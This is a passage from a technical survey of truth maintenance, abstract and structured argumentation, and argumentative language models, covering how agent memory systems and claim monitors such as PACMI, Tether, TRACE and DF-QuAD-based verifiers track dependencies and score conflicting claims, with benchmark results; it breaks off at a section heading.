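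In *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators supply the links. Suppose an agent's note about a hotel supports a recommendation, and a booking plan uses that recommendation. The agent then learns that the hotel has sold out. A language model classifies this as an update to the original note, which PACMI marks as superseded. PACMI then follows the links and marks the recommendation as needing verification and the plan as historical only. It keeps the text of all three because an old note may correctly answer a question about the past. In the paper's tests, a system that rewrote its notes in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly.

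On 300 questions, PACMI was 99% accurate, compared with 90% for the best alternative. It made 400 extra model calls, while the alternative made 100. Most of the gain seems to come from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated, since accuracy fell to 83% without it. When the researchers stopped PACMI from following links, errors rose only from 3 to 11 (p = 0.0574, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Each case had only six notes, and the new evidence was nearly always in the answering model's input, so the model could often answer correctly without the links.

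PACMI also has no equivalent of Doyle's search for remaining support. It downgrades any note it can reach from a superseded one, so it would mark V for verification even though T and B still support V. The benchmark contains no such case.

Tether gets its links from the agent's own memory writer, a model call that turns each session into short records. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, designed Tether for tasks such as publishing software. A library may pass a security check because the components it uses passed, and those components may depend on a signing key. If someone later revokes the key, the notice will probably mention only the key. An ordinary memory still contains the accurate record that the library passed, so the agent may publish the library without checking it again.

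When Tether's writer records a check, it also lists the exact versions the result depends on. Before the agent reads a result, a conventional program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, the program presents the result as unsettled, and the agent can repeat the check.

With an ordinary memory, the agent published 844 of 1,364 objects whose failure lay upstream, or 62%. With Tether, it published four, or 0.3%, and made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was equally safe for these objects but required 32% more checks than Tether. Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the results that were still correct, always because a newer version of something upstream existed.

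This experiment tests whether Tether leaves unrelated results alone, but not whether it recognises alternative support. An object passes only if everything it depends on passes, so no object can lose one source of support and still pass because of another.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on a judging model to find links that nobody recorded between saved items and later events. It deals with an agent that leaves a team and returns after the shared plans have changed. If the team has picked a new destination, a saved train recommendation may be useless even though no later message mentions the train. When the agent returns, TRACE searches for events that might undermine each saved item, and the model then judges whether they do. The agent can't act on rejected items, but TRACE may keep them for auditing.

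On a benchmark of such unstated conflicts, TRACE's accuracy ranged from 52.3% to 88.8%, depending on which model acted as the agent. This was 18.5 to 27.5 points above the best alternative in the main comparison, but TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens. Removing the search for unstated conflicts lowered accuracy by 25.8 points with one of the models, so the judging model contributes a lot. On a smaller set, CUPMem, a system that revises its memory as new information arrives, scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9%, using about four times as many tokens as TRACE.

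On another benchmark, TRACE made 92.6–98.3% of the valid information available and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the invalid information. Restoring the agent's whole memory also restores any outdated information in it, while starting with an empty memory loses the valid information. But TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler systems when the updates included an explicit statement of what they replaced.

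### A research record compared with the classical systems

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a record for AI agents that run experiments and write papers. The record links evidence to claims, decisions and statements in the manuscript, so a correction to an experiment affects everything that relied on it. The software that runs each stage of the research declares the links.

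Unlike PACMI, this record distinguishes evidence that supports a claim only in combination from evidence that could support it alone. A claim stays live as long as at least one sufficient set of evidence is intact, along with any premise that every set requires. Kumar and colleagues map their record onto the two classical designs roughly as follows.

| AutoResearch record | Doyle's design | De Kleer's design |
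|---|---|---|
| Original evidence or experiment | Premise or active assumption | Assumption |
| One sufficient set of evidence | IN list of one justification | One environment |
| All sufficient sets for a claim | All the claim's justifications | The claim's label |
| Premise required by every set | On the IN list of every justification | In every environment |
| Evidence derived from other evidence | Derived node with its own justification | Environments that include those of its sources |
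| Rejecting or replacing evidence | Retract the assumption and relabel | Remove it from the current set of assumptions |
| Live claim | Node is *in* | The current assumptions include an environment from its label |
| Decision or manuscript statement | Node with its dependencies on the IN list | Label that combines those of its dependencies |
| Contradicting evidence, which only marks a claim as contested | Contradiction node | Nogood |
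| No equivalent | OUT list | Not applicable |
| One current state | One current state | Many sets of assumptions at once |

The researchers also programmed versions of both classical designs and compared them with the AutoResearch record on 3,600 simulated changes. The classical versions identified the affected items correctly every time, and the AutoResearch record did so 3,551 times. Roughly half of the 49 mismatches involved manuscript statements that the record had already blocked for another reason. The others came from duplicate links between the same evidence and claim, which the record can't store separately.

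Unlike the classical designs, AutoResearch applies each change completely or not at all, and it keeps a history in which later entries reveal many kinds of tampering with earlier ones. These features would help an outsider recheck a verdict, though the links could still be wrong.

### When the links have to come from text

If the link between a claim and its evidence is missing, the claim stays in place when the evidence is withdrawn, as W did when the record left out M. Even a few missing links can have a large effect. When Kumar and colleagues randomly deleted 5% of the links in simulated research records, 17.2% of the manuscript statements that should have been blocked were not.

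False links can be just as harmful. Adding 10% false links let 23.4% of the invalid statements through, because a false link can look like an alternative source of support. In Tether, by contrast, false links usually lead only to extra checks, because the program treats every link as a requirement. Someone who extracts links from text therefore needs to know how the system will use them before deciding whether to include a doubtful one.

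Neither AutoResearch nor PACMI has been tested with a model that must infer the links from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call this test the decisive missing experiment for PACMI. Tether's main test required some extraction, but the message that asked for a check also stated the relevant links. Tether's writer recovered 2,574 of those 2,578 links.

Wang and colleagues then made Tether's task harder by stating the links in separate sessions. When the links came before the check, the writer recovered 84.0% of them, and the agent published 9.4% of the objects that had an upstream failure. When the links came after the check, the writer recovered 65.8% and the agent published 22.1%. With the ordinary memory, the agent still published about 60% of these objects in both conditions.

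Almost all of Tether's errors came from extraction. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the record contained the complete chain of links, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Replacing the extracted links with the true ones reduced the overall share of failing objects published from 9.1% to 0.2%.

The choice of model also matters. With the links and checks back in the same session, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash published 0.6% of the objects that had an upstream failure, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B published 30.1%. About half of Qwen's errors involved missing links. In the rest, the writer had failed to record that something upstream had broken, so even perfect links wouldn't have prevented them.

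A similar problem occurred in a trial with 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language. The writer recovered 99.4% of the links between library versions, but it often failed to mark the affected versions when a user mentioned an advisory only in passing. The agent then published about two thirds of those versions.

TRACE does not need every link recorded in advance, but its judging model can miss a connection when the agent returns. Accuracy fell from 73.3% after short absences to 43.3% after long ones, while token use roughly doubled. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent using Tether with incomplete links still check everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

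## Abstract argumentation: deciding which conflicting claims stand

A truth maintenance system works out what to withdraw when a claim loses its support. It is less useful when two supported claims can't both be true, because Doyle's system chooses arbitrarily which assumption to drop. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, starts from the conflicts instead. Given a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, Dung's theory determines which arguments someone could reasonably accept together. The guiding idea is that an argument stands if it and the arguments accepted with it can counter every attack on it.

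### Arguments, attacks and extensions

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B, which can be true without B attacking A. Dung deliberately ignores what is inside an argument, which could be a single claim or a long derivation.

In the museum conversation, R (the notice is a year old) attacks N ("Closed on Monday"), and N attacks M (the museum opens on Mondays).

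A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks each of that argument's attackers. Here {R} defends M, because R attacks M's only attacker. Every set defends R, even the empty set, because R has no attackers. The other definitions build on this one.

| Kind of set | Definition | Museum sets that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | No member attacks a member | ∅, {R}, {N}, {M}, {R, M} |
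| Admissible | Conflict-free, and defends all its members | ∅, {R}, {R, M} |
| Complete extension | Admissible, and contains everything it defends | {R, M} |
| Grounded extension | The smallest complete extension | {R, M} |
| Preferred extension | An admissible set that isn't part of a larger one | {R, M} |
| Stable extension | Conflict-free, and attacks every argument outside it | {R, M} |

The set {M} is conflict-free but not admissible, because it has no answer to N.

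### Computing the grounded extension

Dung defines a function F that takes a set of arguments S and returns all the arguments that S defends. To find the grounded extension of a finite framework, a program starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly:

E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = F(Eₖ), stopping when Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ.

The first round accepts the arguments that nothing attacks. Each later round adds the arguments defended by those already accepted. In the museum case, E₁ is {R} and E₂ is {R, M}. E₃ is the same as E₂, so the program stops. Without R, the program would accept N in the first round and never accept M.

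This gives each argument one of three statuses. An argument is accepted if it is in the grounded extension, rejected if an accepted argument attacks it, and undecided otherwise. With R present, a monitor should report that M is accepted, that N counts against it, and that only R answers N, because M would no longer be accepted if someone withdrew R.

Dung proves that a finite framework with no loops of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. The choice between these four definitions of an extension therefore matters only when attacks form a loop.

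### When two claims attack each other

If R is absent and M and N attack each other, they form the smallest such loop between two claims. Each argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. But {M} and {N} are both admissible, since each argument defends itself by attacking the other. They are the two preferred extensions, and both are stable. In Dung's example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't.

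A monitor should report an unresolved conflict between M and N here, and show the two preferred extensions as the positions a user could take. It shouldn't call M false or withdraw it in favour of N. If it reported just one of the extensions as the answer, another run could pick the other and reverse the verdict.

The conflict needn't affect the rest of the record. Suppose we add one argument for W (a Monday visit is possible) and two for V (a visit is possible on this trip). N also attacks the argument for W and the first argument for V, because both rely on M. The second argument for V relies on T and B, and nothing attacks it, so it is in the grounded extension. The monitor can therefore report that some visit is possible while W remains undecided. The user needs a verdict on V rather than on either argument for it. *The complexity landscape of claim-augmented argumentation frameworks*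 (Dvořák, Greßler and colleagues, 2023) studies an extension of Dung's theory designed for such questions about conclusions.

Adding R, which attacks N, breaks the tie. The first round accepts R, which defends M, so M is accepted and N is rejected. Dung opens with a similar exchange between speakers from two countries at war. One blames the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing recognition. The other replies that the refusal is mutual, so neither side prevails. The first speaker then justifies their own side's refusal, and their position stands until someone answers that justification.

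The grounded extension can be more cautious than necessary. Suppose one notice gives the museum's closing time as four and another as six. The notices attack each other, and both attack an old listing that gives nine. The listing attacks the claim that the user will be free for dinner at eight. Each of the two preferred extensions contains one notice, and both include the dinner claim. The grounded extension is empty because neither notice is accepted, so no accepted claim defeats the listing. A monitor that used only the grounded extension would leave the dinner claim undecided, although the user will be free whichever notice is right.

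### The cost of considering every position

The grounded extension can be computed quickly. Each round either adds an argument or ends the process, so *n* arguments need at most *n* + 1 rounds, and each round requires only a pass through the list of attacks. The running time is therefore polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

A framework can have many preferred extensions. Ten separate disputes, each between two arguments that attack each other, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 preferred extensions, one for each way of choosing one argument from every pair. On the same framework, the grounded method stops after one round without accepting any arguments.

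A program doesn't always need to list them all, but the questions it might ask about them are hard too.

| Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is this argument in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
| Is this argument in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is this set a preferred extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is this argument in every preferred extension? | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

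Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, explain the class NP in terms of witnesses. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a witness, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding it might take much longer. For the second question in the table, the witness is an admissible set that contains the argument, since every admissible set is part of some preferred extension. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them.

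If a monitor reports that a claim belongs to some defensible position and stores that position, an outside auditor can check the report quickly. No equally quick check is known for a report that no defensible position includes the claim, so the auditor may have to repeat the search.

The third result comes from *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions* and the fourth from Dvorak, Jarvisalo and colleagues (2014). The fourth question is harder because even a counterexample is difficult to check. The counterexample is a preferred extension that lacks the argument, and checking it requires showing that the set is preferred. These results describe worst cases, and Dvorak and colleagues found in early experiments that a method using a solver for logical formulas outperformed existing systems. The grounded extension is still the safer default for a monitor that checks every turn of a conversation.

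### How this relates to Doyle's labels

Doyle's labellings and Dung's extensions are connected through logic programs, which are sets of rules that can depend on the absence of a claim as well as its presence. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, translates each of Doyle's justifications into one such rule. Once the notice and the remark have both arrived, the relevant rules are:

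- R.
- N, if R is absent.
- M, if N is absent.

A standard way to interpret such a program is to find its stable models. To test a guessed set of claims, say {R, M}, we first delete every rule that requires the absence of something in the guess, which removes the rule for N. We then delete the remaining conditions about absence, which turns the rule for M into a plain statement of M. The guess is a stable model if the remaining rules produce exactly the guessed claims, and here they do.

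According to Beck, Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that the acceptable labellings of a truth maintenance network are the stable models of its program. Dung proves that the stable models of a program match the stable extensions of a framework built from it. So in the museum case, the nodes that Doyle's system labels *in* are the arguments Dung's theory accepts. Elkan also showed that deciding whether a network has any acceptable labelling is NP-complete.

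The two approaches differ when M and N each hold in the absence of the other. The program then has two stable models. Doyle's system settles on one of them, whereas the grounded extension includes neither claim.

They also differ on loops with no acceptable labelling, such as Mason's three-node example. Represented as attacks, it is a ring of three arguments with no stable extension. Given the single rule "x, if x is absent", Beck's version of Doyle's procedure labels x *in*, with x as its own support, though the program has no stable model. Doyle regarded such loops as bugs, but Dung argues that the absence of a stable extension needn't indicate a mistake. In one of his examples, five people want to pair off. Two love each other, and the other three form a love triangle in which no pairing would last. The preferred extension pairs the couple and leaves the other three unpaired.

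This is a good reason for a monitor not to rely on stable extensions. One ring of three leaves the whole framework without a stable extension, so the monitor could not give a verdict even on claims unrelated to the ring. Grounded and preferred extensions always exist.

Dung also shows how to run the theory as a logic program with two rules. An argument is accepted if it isn't defeated, and it is defeated if an accepted argument attacks it. Under a cautious interpretation called the well-founded model, these rules give exactly the grounded extension. Anyone with the list of attacks can therefore recompute every verdict using a general-purpose logic programming tool.

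### Accepted claims can still contradict each other

"Conflict-free" means free of *recorded* attacks. If nobody recorded that N attacks M, the program would accept both "The museum opens on Mondays" and "Closed on Monday". The system that He and colleagues describe in *Grounded Continuation*, which checks new statements in a conversation against a dependency record, has the same limit, because its proof that the claims in good standing are conflict-free covers only the attacks in its record. Dvořák and Dunne divide argumentation into three steps: building the arguments and identifying conflicts, choosing which arguments to accept, and drawing conclusions. Dung's theory covers only the second step.

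A language model may fail to extract an attack from the text, but a system can also omit one by design. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a fact-checking method that gives each piece of evidence a credibility score. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. If their scores are equal, neither attacks, so both can end up in the grounded extension.

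The method can still be useful, because a language model receives the evidence and the scores before giving the final answer. When Han and colleagues used the grounded extension to filter the evidence, accuracy was higher than with ordinary retrieval in all six settings they compared. But on one of the datasets, the method worked better without the filter. These results measure the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show that the accepted evidence was consistent.

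Some contradictions also can't be recorded as an attack between two of the original claims. In the earlier university example, the conditional, the claim that fees are high and the claim that the student is poor conflict only when all three are combined, so a program that looks for attacks between pairs will accept them all.

*Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, by Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, studies frameworks with uncertain elements, which offer a partial remedy for attacks that someone suspects but can't confirm. Suppose the notice might belong to a different museum, so that N may or may not attack M. A program can compute M's status both ways. If R is present, M is accepted either way. If R is absent, M's status depends on whether the attack is real, and the monitor should check which museum the notice belongs to. This method doesn't help if nobody listed the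 attack as possible.

### Building the arguments from rules

Structured argumentation derives the attacks from the contents of the arguments. ASPIC+, a leading version developed by Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil, starts with premises, strict rules that always hold, and defeasible rules that usually hold. A program chains these into arguments and looks for conflicts between them. In the university example, it can combine the claim about fees with the conditional to conclude that no poor student has enrolled, and this argument attacks the claim that one has.

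Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, list the three standard kinds of attack, each of which has a museum example:

- **Undermining** attacks an ordinary premise. "Closed on Monday" undermines M if the assistant simply assumed M.
- **Rebutting** attacks a conclusion reached by a defeasible rule. "Monday is fully booked, so a Monday visit isn't possible" rebuts W.
- **Undercutting** attacks the use of a defeasible rule. The notice's age undercuts the step from "the notice lists Monday as a closing day" to "the museum is closed on Monday".

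The term "undercutting" describes R's role better than an arrow alone does. The age of the notice is a reason not to rely on it, but it isn't evidence that the museum is open on Monday.

Users can also rank premises and rules, and these preferences determine whether some attacks succeed. Under the last-link principle, the program compares two arguments mainly by the last defeasible rules they use. Under the weakest-link principle, it also considers earlier rules and premises. The same preferences can therefore lead to different verdicts. The program then passes the successful attacks to Dung's method. (Another approach replaces accept-or-reject verdicts with numerical strengths.)

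Rules alone don't guarantee consistent conclusions. Suppose a program infers defeasibly from an email that a visit is in the morning, and from a calendar entry that it is in the evening. Two strict rules state that a morning visit starts before noon and that an evening visit doesn't. The resulting conclusions contradict each other, but neither can be rebutted, because rebuttal works only on a conclusion whose last step is defeasible, and here both last steps are strict. If these are the only rules, the program finds no attacks and accepts every conclusion.

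Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud used an example with this structure in 2007 to argue that argumentation systems should satisfy certain rationality postulates. The main ones are:

- **Closure:** if a strict rule leads from accepted conclusions to a further conclusion, the system accepts that conclusion too.
- **Direct consistency:** the system never accepts both a claim and its denial.
- **Indirect consistency:** no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

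One remedy is transposition, which adds the contrapositive of each strict rule. If a morning visit always starts before noon, then a visit that doesn't start before noon isn't a morning visit. The program can now argue from the calendar entry to "this isn't a morning visit", which rebuts the defeasible conclusion from the email. A similar argument from the email rebuts the conclusion from the calendar entry. The two sides now attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, and neither time is in the grounded extension.

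ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates under certain conditions. These include that the strict rules are closed under transposition or a similar principle, that the strict rules and unchallengeable premises are consistent together, and that the method of comparing arguments is suitable. Software doesn't always enforce these conditions. The engine behind ArgGYM uses strict rules as written and doesn't add their transposed versions, so Deveci and colleagues check separately whether a model's proposed changes cause the engine to accept both a claim and its denial. A monitor built on such an engine should run the same check. Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only contradictions that follow from the rules. If no rule connects "The museum is closed throughout May" with "The museum opens this Monday", the program can accept both even when that Monday falls in May.

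### Can language models do this reasoning themselves?

A separate engine might seem unnecessary if a language model could reliably work out which claims stand. Deveci and colleagues tested whether models can do this in September 2026, using 1,440 generated problems covering twelve tasks in ASPIC+. An answer counted as a complete success only if it met every requirement of the task. The table gives success rates, in percent, for four models at their highest tested reasoning setting.

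| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve tasks | 82.4 | 45.0 | 39.3 | 29.0 |
| Translate a description into premises and rules | 99.2 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Label claims under grounded semantics | 61.7 | 34.2 | 35.8 | 15.8 |
| Predict which claims change after an update | 86.7 | 46.7 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Explain why a claim fails | 57.5 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 20.0 |

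The labelling task is the closest to a monitor's job. Models usually labelled most claims correctly but made at least one mistake. Gemini's partial-credit score was 97.1 out of 100 and Qwen's was 88.7. Mistakes were more common for claims with long derivations and for undecided claims. A monitor most needs to recognise undecided claims, because it should abstain on them.

Performance also fell as the problems became more complex. Qwen labelled every claim correctly in 72.5% of problems at the first five levels and 10.0% at the last five. Across 20 model configurations, only 6 of the 11,671 failed answers on the analysis tasks were correct but wrongly formatted.

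Training helped more with changing a set of arguments than with analysing one. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B using the engine's verdicts as rewards, and its overall success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On tasks that required the model to add rules, premises or preferences to produce a given result, the rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analysis tasks, which matter more for monitoring, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

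The study didn't include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, and its best result was far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34.5%. Stronger models may come close to perfect scores on problems of this size. Even then, there would be a case for a separate engine, because it applies the same definitions every time and a second program can check its work. Deveci and colleagues reran 11,400 evaluations on an independently written engine, which gave the same grounded status for every claim.

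The translation results somewhat support having a model write the rules and an engine work out what follows. Gemini and DeepSeek were much better at translating descriptions than at labelling claims, though Qwen and GPT-OSS weren't. The descriptions came from sentence templates, so they were probably easier to translate than ordinary prose.

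## Argumentative language models: scoring a claim by the arguments for and against it

In Dung's theory, one unanswered attack is enough to defeat a claim, however weak the attack is. Argumentative language models use numerical strengths instead, so good reasons for a claim can outweigh a poor reason against it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced the method for deciding whether a statement is true. It has three steps:

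1. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and sometimes further arguments about those arguments.
2. The same model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

An argumentative language model's verdict always follows from the recorded arguments and scores. Chain-of-thought, the obvious alternative, has a model write out its reasoning before answering, but the answer may not follow from that reasoning or may have been produced in some other way.

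### The framework and the formula

The arguments form a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, written ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩. A is the set of arguments, including the claim. R⁻ lists which arguments attack which, R⁺ lists which support which, and no pair appears in both. The function τ gives each argument its base score. Freedman and colleagues use only trees, with the claim at the root and every other argument attacking or supporting exactly one parent. A program can therefore start at the leaves and work towards the root.

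Their main formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers into one number, vₐ, and those of its supporters into another, vₛ. Both use the same function:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ), or 0 if there are no arguments.

If v₀ is the argument's base score, its final strength is:

- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ), if vₛ is greater than vₐ
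- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ), otherwise.

Suppose M, the claim that the museum opens on Mondays, has a base score of 0.5. The museum's website supports it with a strength of 0.8, a guidebook supports it with a strength of 0.5, and the notice, N, attacks it with a strength of 0.6. Then vₛ = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and vₐ = 0.6, so the strength of M is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the verdict is "true". The table shows how one correction by a user would change this.

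| Correction | vₛ | vₐ | Strength of M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | True |
| Lower the website's score from 0.8 to 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.475 | False |
| Raise the notice's score from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | True |
| Add R ("the notice is a year old") as an attack on N, with a score of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | True |
| Add a second guidebook, also with a score of 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.675 | True |

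In Dung's theory, R would defeat N completely, but here it only halves N's strength. The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which counts the guidebooks as separate evidence even if one copied the other.

### Accuracy in the original tests

Freedman and colleagues converted three sets of exam-style questions into statements and tested the method on 500 statements from each set, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. In the one-layer version, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against. The two-layer version adds one argument supporting and one attacking each of these.

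The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seven models from 2023 and 2024. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Ask for a confidence score for the claim | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5, one layer | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5, two layers | 67 | 61 | 56 |
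| Arguments, model scores the claim, one layer | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| Arguments, model scores the claim, two layers | 73 | 65 | 58 |

At best, the method roughly matches chain-of-thought. It scored about two points lower on average, though it did better with some models. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only on MedClaim, scored 85% with chain-of-thought and 83% with the best argumentative version.

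The arguments seem to contribute little. When the model scores the claim, the formula starts from the same kind of estimate as in the second row. Adding one layer of arguments then raises average accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.0%. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy falls to about 60%.

### Contesting a verdict

The method's main advantage is contestability, meaning that a user can dispute a verdict and the system will respond predictably. Nothing guarantees how a chatbot will react to an objection.

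Freedman and colleagues define two properties. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. R is therefore pro, because it attacks an attacker of M. The properties are:

- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
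- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD satisfies both. Strengthening a supporter can only raise its parent's strength, and strengthening an attacker can only lower it, so each attack along the path reverses the direction of the effect. All the corrections to the museum example follow this pattern.

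The properties do allow a correction to have no effect. If the website had a strength of 1, vₛ would be 1 whatever the guidebook's score. With another formula, quadratic energy, a correction always has an effect as long as no base score is exactly 0 or 1, and this formula was only slightly less accurate in the tests. Even when a correction has an effect, it may be too small to change the verdict. For example, the notice's score would have to reach 0.9 to make the verdict on M "false".

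The properties also do not depend on whether the user is right. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrongly rejects a claim because of a fallacious argument. Lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrects the verdict, but the same change to a sound argument could make a correct verdict wrong. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts the weights of links until the claim reaches whatever strength the user wants. A monitor that accepts corrections should therefore keep the original scores and record who changed them.

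*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website for making such corrections. Users can change a score with a slider, add an argument, or raise an objection in a chat window. The app can turn the objection into an argument. Users can also upload PDFs for the model to draw on. Each argument can have up to four supporting and four attacking arguments, in one or two layers. The app handles only yes-or-no questions and uses one OpenAI model at a time. The paper doesn't test whether the app helps people make better decisions.

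The app offers three formulas, and an outsider needs to know which one produced a verdict because the choice can change it. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker with a strength of 0.9 and two supporters with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.19, quadratic energy gives 0.37 and a third formula, based on Euler's number, gives 0.41. All three are below 0.5, but if strengths between one third and two thirds counted as "uncertain", only DF-QuAD would return "false". DF-QuAD also ignores the number of arguments when both sides include at least one with a strength of 1, so a hundred such attackers and a single such supporter would cancel out.

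### Corrections that apply to later cases

A correction in the app affects only the current question. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, which reuses the same arguments across cases, and tests it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes arguments for and against each of nine treatments, along with the conditions under which each argument applies. For a new patient, a model extracts the relevant details, the program removes arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores the rest.

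In a case study, ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly for one fictional patient. The researchers adjusted the scores of arguments about one radiotherapy regimen and clarified the definitions of two patient details relevant to surgery. Across all 360 fictional patients, the share of recommendations matching the expected labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%. Asking the same model directly also gave 87.8%, but produced no shared set of arguments to correct.

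Reusing general arguments also means that any flaw in them affects every patient. Dejl and colleagues think this is why the share of ArgEval's recommendations that matched the labels ranged from 44% to 88%, depending on the model and settings.

### The model judges its own arguments

Anyone who has the tree of arguments can confirm that a base score of 0.5, supporters of 0.8 and 0.5 and an attacker of 0.6 give 0.65, but not that the website deserves its 0.8. The model being checked both writes the arguments and scores them. If it wrongly believes that the museum opens on Mondays, it may invent evidence for this and rate it highly. The scoring prompt also includes the statement that the argument supports or attacks, so the model could favour the side it already agrees with, and the tree would not show that this was the reason for its scores.

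Such a verdict is only partly auditable, because arguments that come from the model's memory can't be traced to a source text.

Language models may also score arguments poorly. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of 46 tasks, found that judging the quality of arguments was the hardest of five argumentation skills for them. Their scores can be too similar to be useful. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for scores, which clustered tightly around 0.83. If every argument scores about the same, the side with more arguments wins, and when each side has one argument, the two nearly cancel out. Scores based on the model's word probabilities varied more, but that helps only if better arguments get higher scores.

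### Other ways to estimate the scores

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares asking the model for a score with three other methods. These methods measure how similar ten of the model's responses are, on the theory that a confident model gives similar responses each time.

The researchers tested three models on the same three datasets, with four versions of the argumentative method, making 36 combinations. Simply asking the model was most accurate in 25 of these and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. It also most often had the best Brier score, which measures how far the final strengths are from the true labels. However, the models were small, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

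This supports asking for scores as a practical choice, but it doesn't answer the objection. Simply asking still gave accuracies of only 57% to 82%. The more elaborate methods have a similar problem, because a model with a firm but mistaken belief may produce much the same arguments every time.

### Using another model as the scorer

Another response is to use different models to write and score the arguments. In Ng, Jiang and colleagues' *MArgE* (2025), three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim, and can write up to three more about each of those. A program merges the three resulting trees of arguments, and a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scores the arguments. In one example, it gave two poor arguments scores of 0.05 each, so they had little effect on the verdict.

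The table compares the two-layer version with GPT-4o mini working alone, in percent.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

MArgE beat GPT-4o mini on two of the three datasets, but only when GPT-4o mini scored the claim as well as the arguments. Scoring the claim too raised accuracy by about 13 points on average across all versions. So although the arguments can improve on the scorer's opinion, the result still depends mostly on that opinion. An independent scorer guards against a model favouring its own arguments, but users then have to trust the scorer.

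Ng and colleagues also tried merging arguments with similar meanings, which should reduce double counting, but merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Overall accuracy varied little when they repeated the tests, but this doesn't show that each claim got the same verdict every time.

### Training the scorer

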